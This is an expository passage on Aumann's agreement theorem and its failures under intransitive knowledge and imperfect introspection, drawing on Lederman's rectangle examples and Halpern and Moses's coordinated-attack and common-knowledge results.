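Two agents can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree, if those probabilities are not common knowledge. In Aumann's counterexample there are four equally likely worlds, a, b, c and d, and A is true at a and d. The first agent's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, and the second agent's are {a, b, c} and {d}. At a, the first agent gives A probability 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But the second agent cannot rule out c, where the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

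Agents can reach agreement by exchanging their probabilities. Suppose two people know nothing about a coin's bias and each sees one toss. The first sees heads and the second sees tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but Aumann's theorem implies that they will keep revising until their probabilities are equal.

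Michael Bacharach extended the agreement theorem from probabilities to decisions in general. *Agreeing on decisions* (Tarbush 2013) explains that the extension requires agents who would make the same decision given the same information, and who obey a version of the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if an agent would make the same decision whichever of several mutually exclusive things it learned, it must also make that decision when it knows only that one of them is true. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that knowing only this would correspond to a union of the agent's partition cells, whereas an agent's information in a partition model is always a single cell. Tarbush answers the objection by adding counterfactual worlds in which the agent knows less than it really does.

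The principle applies only to mutually exclusive events, so it does not cover information sets that overlap. The caretaker accepts the stranger's bet given {1, 2} and given {2, 3} but declines it given {1, 2, 3}. This does not violate the principle, because the first two sets both contain 2.

### Agreement when introspection fails

Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved Aumann's theorem without assuming negative introspection. The proof covers agents whose knowledge is true and who know what they know (positive introspection), even if they do not always know what they do not know. Positive introspection alone is enough if the agents' prior gives probability zero to worlds in which they would be mistaken.

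The person who remembers only good news illustrates why. Write GG for two good reports, and GB and BG for the mixed cases. Suppose it is common knowledge that her probability for A is q, so that it is q given each of her information sets {GG, GB}, {GG, BG} and {GG}. Adding the first two sets counts GG twice, and subtracting the third corrects for this:

> p(A) = p(A ∩ {GG, GB}) + p(A ∩ {GG, BG}) − p(A ∩ {GG})

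Each term on the right is q times the probability of the corresponding information set. The same combination of those probabilities equals 1, so p(A) = q. Someone with the same prior who had received no reports would also give A the probability q. So the two could not agree to disagree, although the way she remembers makes her lose money on some bets.

Geanakoplos turned this method into an exact condition for agreement, called balancedness. It concerns the events that an agent knows whenever they are true. For each such event, it must be possible to give every information set a number, positive or negative, so that the numbers of the sets containing a given world add up to 1 if the world is in the event and to 0 if it is not. If every agent satisfies nondelusion and balancedness, agents with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. If one agent's information is not balanced, that agent can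 agree to disagree with some second agent who has a partition, under some common prior.

Balancedness does not require transitivity. On the caretaker's original gauge, with levels 0 to 10, the only non-empty event that she knows whenever it is true is the whole set of levels. Her information sets at levels 0, 3, 6 and 9 are {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {8, 9, 10}, which together include each level exactly once. The condition is therefore met by giving these four sets the number 1 and the others 0. The unmarked clock with sixty positions and a margin of 5 also meets it, because every position belongs to eleven information sets and each set can have the number 1/11. So agents cannot agree to disagree in the standard examples of intransitive knowledge, in which an agent estimates a single quantity with a fixed margin.

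The theorem can fail with two quantities. In Lederman's example, Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres in height or width. Lederman also mentions a simplified version with six equally likely rectangles, four of which count as extreme: 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11.

| Actual rectangle (cm) | Others she cannot rule out | Extreme rectangles in her information set |
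|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10.5 × 10.5 | 1 of 2 |
| 10 × 11 | 10.5 × 10.5 | 1 of 2 |
| 10.5 × 10.5 | 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 11 × 10.5 | 2 of 4 |
| 11 × 10.5 | 10.5 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11 | 2 of 4 |
| 11.5 × 10 | 11 × 10.5 | 1 of 2 |
| 11.5 × 11 | 11 × 10.5 | 1 of 2 |

Clarisse gives probability 1/2 to the rectangle being extreme, whichever rectangle she sees. Walter knows how the experiment works but does not see the rectangle, so he gives the same event probability 4/6, or 2/3. Neither probability changes from world to world, so both are common knowledge, and the two agree to disagree even though they have the same priors and both condition on what they know.

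Lederman's full version adds two outcomes in which Clarisse learns from a card that the rectangle is one of a certain pair. Her introspection is perfect in these outcomes, but the agents still disagree, with probabilities of 1/2 and 5/8. Agreement therefore depends on common knowledge that the agents' introspection is perfect, which they lack because Walter cannot rule out the other outcomes. The possibility of mistakes has a similar effect. Suppose there are two worlds, α and β, and one agent is certain of β in both, while another cannot rule out either. If β is the actual world, neither agent believes anything false. Yet each is certain of what probability the other gives to β, and their probabilities differ.

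Philosophers and economists have used Aumann's theorem to argue that rational people who openly disagree must have different priors. Lederman's examples undermine this argument, because people may share a prior without common knowledge that they are all introspective or free of error. They may also share a prior without common knowledge of which prior it is, and Lederman shows that this too allows them to disagree.

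There can be common knowledge even in models where KK fails. Clarisse's probability is common knowledge, but only because it never varies. If margins for error apply to every subject, including what people know about one another, then perhaps nothing informative is ever common knowledge. Lederman notes that some reasons for rejecting KK lead to this conclusion. The agreement theorem would then still hold for agents with partitions but would rarely apply to people.

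### Common knowledge and imprecise timing

Physical systems can fail to gain common knowledge even when every agent has a partition. Halpern and Moses explain this with the problem of two generals who will win only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack if no message gets through. Suppose they had a plan that sometimes led to an attack and guaranteed that neither would attack alone. Among the cases in which they attack, consider one with the fewest delivered messages. If the enemy had captured the messenger carrying the last of these, its sender would have noticed no difference and would still have attacked. The plan would then require the other general to attack too, with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the assumption that the number was already the smallest. So no such plan exists, however many acknowledgements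 the generals send.

Guaranteed delivery is not enough either if its timing is uncertain. Suppose machine R sends machine D a message that arrives either immediately or after exactly one second, and the message does not say when R sent it. R can be sure that D has the message only after one second. D does not know whether the message was delayed, so it must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that R knows it has arrived. If the message was delayed, D's wait ends two seconds after R sent it, so R must wait two seconds to be sure that D knows this. Each further layer of "R knows that D knows" takes another second, so the machines never reach all the layers.

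If the machines shared a perfect clock and the message included the time of sending, they would have common knowledge one second later. Real clocks differ slightly, but gaining common knowledge requires all the agents' records to change at exactly the same moment. This is because every agent knows that something is common knowledge as soon as it is, and none can know this earlier. Halpern and Moses prove that if the relative timing of events at different machines is always slightly uncertain, the machines can never gain common knowledge that they did not have at the start.

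"Everyone knows E" is true when E holds in every world that at least one agent cannot rule out. For agents with partitions, the relation "at least one of them cannot tell these worlds apart" is a tolerance relation, and often an intransitive one. Each repetition of "everyone knows" requires E to hold in worlds one step further along this relation. The caretaker's gauge has the same structure, and each extra K has the same effect there.

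Halpern and Moses define weaker notions that machines can attain:

- *ε-common knowledge.* Within some period of length ε, everyone comes to know both the fact and that it is ε-common knowledge. A broadcast that always reaches everyone within ε seconds of the first delivery is enough, and it lets agents act within ε seconds of one another.
- *Eventual common knowledge.* Everyone comes to know these things sooner or later. This requires guaranteed delivery but no limit on the delay.
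- *Timestamped common knowledge.* Everyone knows these things when their own clock shows a certain time. The clocks need not agree exactly.

None of these helps the generals, because their messages may never arrive. They could settle for high probability. Dov Monderer and Samet called a fact common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. If a single message gets through 99 per cent of the time and needs no acknowledgement, then once it arrives, its arrival is common 0.99-belief. Monderer and Samet also proved an approximate agreement theorem for agents with partitions and a common prior. If the agents' posteriors for an event are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.02 when p is 0.99.
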